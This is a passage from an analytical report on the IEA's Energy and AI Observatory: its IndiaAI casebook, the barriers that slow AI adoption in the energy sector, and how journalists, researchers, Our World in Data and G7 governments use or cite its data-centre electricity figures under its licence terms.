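The casebook is the main addition since the launch, though the IEA published it separately from the Observatory. The agency made it with the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, for the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Energetica India's *IndiaAI and IEA launch global call for abstracts on AI's real-world energy* (2025) reported the call on 14 November, with 200-word abstracts due a week later. The organisers received 72 abstracts, and a committee of Indian officials and the IEA chose 15 that had measurable effects and could be scaled up.

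This selection process is easier to follow than the Observatory's, but the evidence is of the same kind. The partners state in a disclaimer that responsibility for the accuracy of the data "rests solely with the submitting authors". This matters in the first case, where the summary describes a system "deployed at a biorefinery" that raised biofuel output by 18–27%, but the full text shows that the reactors are pilot-scale.

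The IEA doesn't appear to have added the 15 cases to the Observatory. It put them in separate chapters from the Observatory's 20, and Spencer and Singh still treated the two collections as separate in April 2026. The casebook's 20 Observatory cases are the original ones from June 2025, so the Observatory's collection seems not to have grown in its first eight months.

The survey of AI uptake that the IEA planned for 2026 had apparently not appeared by early December. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* refers to "a survey of energy companies by IEA", which could be mistaken for the planned survey. The survey data in the April 2026 report come from the agency's 2025 employment survey, which asked companies to name their greatest barrier to adopting "AI and digital technologies". These data are useful, but they can't show how many companies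 use AI, what they use it for or how often it falls short of their expectations.

### Why energy companies are slow to adopt AI

The barrier cited most often in the employment survey was a lack of digital skills within the company. Between 2018 and 2024, AI specialists' share of the workforce in energy and mining companies averaged 40% below their share in fields like finance, education and technology. Companies can hire consultants instead, but Spencer and Singh note that AI specialists often know little about energy markets and regulation. Survey respondents also cited limited knowledge of what AI can do, which the case studies can help address.

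Data are another problem. Grid companies keep records of faults, demand and equipment in old systems that don't work well together, and security rules limit what they can share. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10–15% of its gas meters are smart. Eco-Business reports that just 10% of global electricity use falls under policies for open electricity data.

Some utilities also have a financial reason to avoid software. In many countries, regulators let them earn a set return on what they invest in equipment. A utility that builds a new power line earns that return for decades, while one that uses AI to carry more power on an existing line may earn less, even if its customers would save money. Spencer and Singh conclude that most successes so far have been individual cases rather than system-wide deployments.

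## Who uses the data, and how

Few people outside the trade press cite the Observatory by name. Journalists, researchers and governments use the IEA's data-centre figures, but they nearly always credit one of the agency's reports. The best evidence of use is a new calculation from the datafile, since nobody can make one without opening it. A mention of the Observatory shows only that the writer has heard of the website, and a writer who cites a report may not have.

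### Our World in Data

The clearest reuse of the datafile is a chart by Our World in Data, a British website that publishes data on global problems. The chart shows data centres' share of electricity demand, using the IEA's figures for data centres and figures for total demand from Ember, an energy research group.

For each region, Our World in Data divides the IEA's figure by the sum of Ember's figures for the countries in that region. It describes these countries as "IEA member countries", but the chart includes Africa, which has no IEA members, so it presumably means all the countries that the IEA counts in each region.

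This method doesn't work for the world as a whole because the IEA gives no figure for Eurasia. Adding up the IEA's regions would leave out Russia, one of the largest users of electricity. Our World in Data uses Ember's world total instead. If Eurasia used 5% of the world's electricity, leaving it out would raise the 2025 share from 1.5% to 1.6%. Our World in Data had only one sentence on its method below the chart in May 2026, and had added the explanation about Eurasia by August.

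Our World in Data downloaded the first datafile in November 2025, nearly five months after its release, but the second only 11 days after its release in April 2026. The chart now credits both files, apparently because the second has no figure for 2020.

Readers can safely conclude from the chart that data centres use a small share of the world's electricity and a much larger share of US electricity, about 5% in 2025. The chart covers only 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the United States and China are the only countries with separate figures. The 1.6% figure for Europe, for example, doesn't show that data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity.

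Data centers' share of the world's electricity rose between 2024 and 2025, although the published figures for both years are 1.5%. The two figures use different totals. In Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), Hannah Ritchie gets the 2025 figure by dividing 485 TWh by the 31,800 TWh that the world generated that year. The same method gives only 1.3% for 2024, when the world generated about 31,000 TWh. The IEA's figure of 1.5% for 2024 evidently uses a smaller total, probably the electricity that reached consumers after grid losses. On that basis, the share rose from 1.5% to 1.7%.

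Ritchie's result also fits the "slightly more than 1.5%" that Spencer and Singh give for 2025. The IEA now seems more likely to have switched to a broader total than to have worded the figure loosely.

The chart has no separate figure for AI, so Ritchie estimates one from the IEA's 2026 report. In that report, AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, or 0.5% of the world's electricity. Ritchie notes that it isn't always clear which data centres count as AI-focused.

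Ritchie also compares the IEA's figures with a series from the research firm S&P Global, which the Energy Institute, a professional body, publishes in its annual *Statistical Review of World Energy*. S&P Global's figure for 2025 is 788 TWh, about 60% higher than the IEA's. It includes cryptocurrency mining, which Ritchie puts at 150 to 200 TWh, or half to two-thirds of the gap. The remaining 100 to 150 TWh probably comes from differences in method, since S&P Global starts from installed capacity and assumes how heavily operators use it.

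Ritchie writes that neither organisation explains its method in detail. That is a little harsh on the IEA, which has published its equations and main assumptions but not the commercial data behind them.

### What the licences allow

The IEA's reports are much easier to reuse than its datafiles. Under the agency's *Terms and conditions*, most of its reports, articles and figures have a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), so anyone may copy, adapt or sell them if they credit the IEA. The licence doesn't cover standalone datasets, "data explorers" or the data annexes of reports. The IEA puts its datafiles under stricter rules, the *Terms of Use for Non-CC Material* (2025).

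Those rules allow people to download a datafile for their own use. They may publish only "insubstantial amounts" of it, occasionally and for non-commercial purposes. Anyone who publishes more than five numbers must show them as a graph or combine them so that readers can't recover the originals. Other uses need the IEA's permission, and the agency may charge for it. In practice:

| Use | Report | Datafile |
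|---|---|---|
| Quote a few figures in a paid newsletter | Allowed with credit | Needs permission |
| Make one graph for a free website | Allowed with credit | Allowed if it shows only a small part of the data |
| Offer 20 figures as a downloadable table | Allowed with credit | Needs permission |
| Post a complete copy online | Allowed with credit | Needs permission |

Exceptions in copyright law, such as fair use, still apply. Officials of IEA member governments may also share the datafiles within their own government. Officials in China, India and Brazil don't have this right, because their countries aren't full members.

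The licence for the tables at the back of the reports is less clear, because the reports are CC BY but the IEA's general terms exclude data annexes. It is safer to ask the IEA before republishing a whole table. On the Observatory, the text of the case studies is probably CC BY, while the interactive tools probably count as data explorers.

Our World in Data lets visitors download its percentages as a spreadsheet. Multiplying one of them by Ember's total gives roughly the IEA's original number. The IEA can grant permission separately, so this isn't evidence that Our World in Data broke the rules, but other people can't assume they have the same permission. Our World in Data publishes its own work under CC BY and tells users to check the original licence for anyone else's data.

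The difference in licences gives writers a practical reason to cite a report even when the same number is in the datafile. This may partly explain why they so rarely cite the data directly.

### The press

Trade publications mentioned the Observatory when it opened (Jones; Technology Magazine). Some largely repeated the IEA's press release, and JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, used almost the same words. AI Magazine (2025) wrote in October that the site gives policymakers and industry leaders the tools to monitor data centres' energy use, but it gave no example of anyone using it that way.

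Later stories rely on other sources. Eco-Business cited the April 2026 report, and so did *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body. The November 2026 Euronews story used the World Energy Outlook. Journalists probably find a new report easier to write about than a website, because it comes with a date, a headline number and a press release.

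Some journalists don't use the IEA's data. *Data centers use more power in the US* (McCarthy, 2026), an article for the American news site Canary Media, uses Energy Institute figures and reports that the United States accounts for nearly 40% of data centres' global electricity use. The share is 46% in the IEA's figures (224 of 485 TWh). The Energy Institute's US amount is still higher, at about 315 TWh, because its global total is 788 TWh.

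### Research papers

Researchers also cite the IEA's two reports on energy and AI. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) lists both in its references, and *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) lists the second.

Old figures can stay in use long after newer ones are published. *TokWatt* (2026), which presents a database of the energy that AI models use to answer requests, came out in October 2026, six months after the IEA published its figure for data centres' electricity use in 2025. It still opens with the IEA's figure for 2024, 415 TWh. The figure is correctly dated, but the next sentence gives an estimate of 447 TWh for 2025 from the research firm Gartner. A reader could easily take the two numbers as a series and conclude that electricity use grew by 8%, while the IEA's own figures show growth of 17%.

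Some researchers do more than quote the numbers. To estimate AI's carbon emissions, de Vries-Gao (2025), in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, started from the IEA's estimate that generating 460 TWh for data centres in 2024 released 182 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is 396 grams per kilowatt-hour. De Vries-Gao had separately estimated that AI systems drew 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and could draw 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025. At the higher level for a full year:

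23 GW × 8,760 hours × 396 g/kWh ≈ 80 million tonnes

The lower level gives about 33 million tonnes. The range is wide because AI's power demand was rising fast. The IEA's later figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres would give about 61 million tonnes at the same rate, well inside the range.

De Vries-Gao found the IEA's carbon figure plausible but not its water figure. The IEA estimated that the power stations supplying data centres consumed 373 billion litres of water in 2023, or about 1 litre per kilowatt-hour. Meta, the only company in the comparison that discloses its indirect use, reported 3.6 litres per kilowatt-hour. De Vries-Gao calculated an average of 3.4 litres for the American data centres of Apple, Google and Meta. At that rate, indirect use worldwide would be about 1,225 billion litres, more than three times the IEA's estimate.

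The IEA's water estimate looks too low. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated 800 billion litres for the United States alone, more than double the IEA's figure for the world. The IEA's figure looks low even if the two counted different things, such as evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. Applying an American average to the whole world is still risky, because the water used per kilowatt-hour varies more than tenfold even between American grids.

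De Vries-Gao also criticises the IEA's dataset because outsiders can't check its commercial sources and because it gives only regional totals for computing capacity, so researchers can't match data centres to the power plants that supply them. These criticisms suggest that de Vries-Gao looked at the datafile, but the only IEA source on data centres that the paper cites is the 2025 report. Citations probably understate how many researchers have used the datafile, and perhaps the Observatory too.

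### Governments and regulators

The most prominent government document to name the Observatory is a statement by the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. They endorsed it at their summit in Canada on 17 June 2025, apparently the day the Observatory opened. In it, the leaders told their ministers to write a work plan on AI and energy by the end of the year. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, this task includes working with international and industry partners on "ongoing data analysis".

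The IEA and Canada's G7 presidency had been holding talks between governments and industry since April, and the IEA ran workshops on AI at the request of Canada's natural resources ministry. G7 energy ministers agreed the plan at their meeting in Toronto that autumn, and the G7 (2025) published it on 31 October. The ministers promised to look for cost-effective solutions to the energy problems of data centres and AI, and to work with the Observatory on this "where appropriate".

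The last two words make the promise very weak, because a government that never uses the Observatory can say that using it wasn't appropriate. The IEA's *Canada 2025* leaves those words out when it describes the commitment, which makes the promise sound firmer than it is. The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, counted 21 commitments in the plan and found that G7 members had kept their earlier priority commitments on AI 92% of the time on average. That record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that governments will use the Observatory, because they can keep this commitment without using it.

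The Observatory is also an odd fit for the task. The ministers wanted ways to power data centres and manage their demand, while the site has estimates of that demand and examples of AI use in the energy industry. They may have had its future contents in mind, or the IEA's wider work. The IEA helped to prepare the plan, so the mention of its website isn't an independent endorsement. The mention shows that G7 governments knew about the Observatory and were willing to work with it, but not that any of them has used its data to make a decision.

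Much of the other material about policy describes what the IEA hopes to achieve. In its launch statement, the agency said the site "aims to inform national and international policymaking". The Sustainable AI Coalition's *IEA Observatory on Energy and AI* lists the project's objectives, including a single place to find essential data. Google's praise for the site is even weaker evidence of use, because the company supplied two of the case studies.

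Regulators and public bodies also keep copies of the reports. The case file of a proceeding before the Régie de l'énergie, Quebec's energy regulator, contains the April 2026 report by Spencer and Singh. A European Commission website on energy use in buildings hosts the IEA's 2025 report. The CC BY licence makes such copying simple. The Quebec filing shows that someone thought the report was relevant to the case, but not that the regulator relied on it or that anyone involved used the Observatory.
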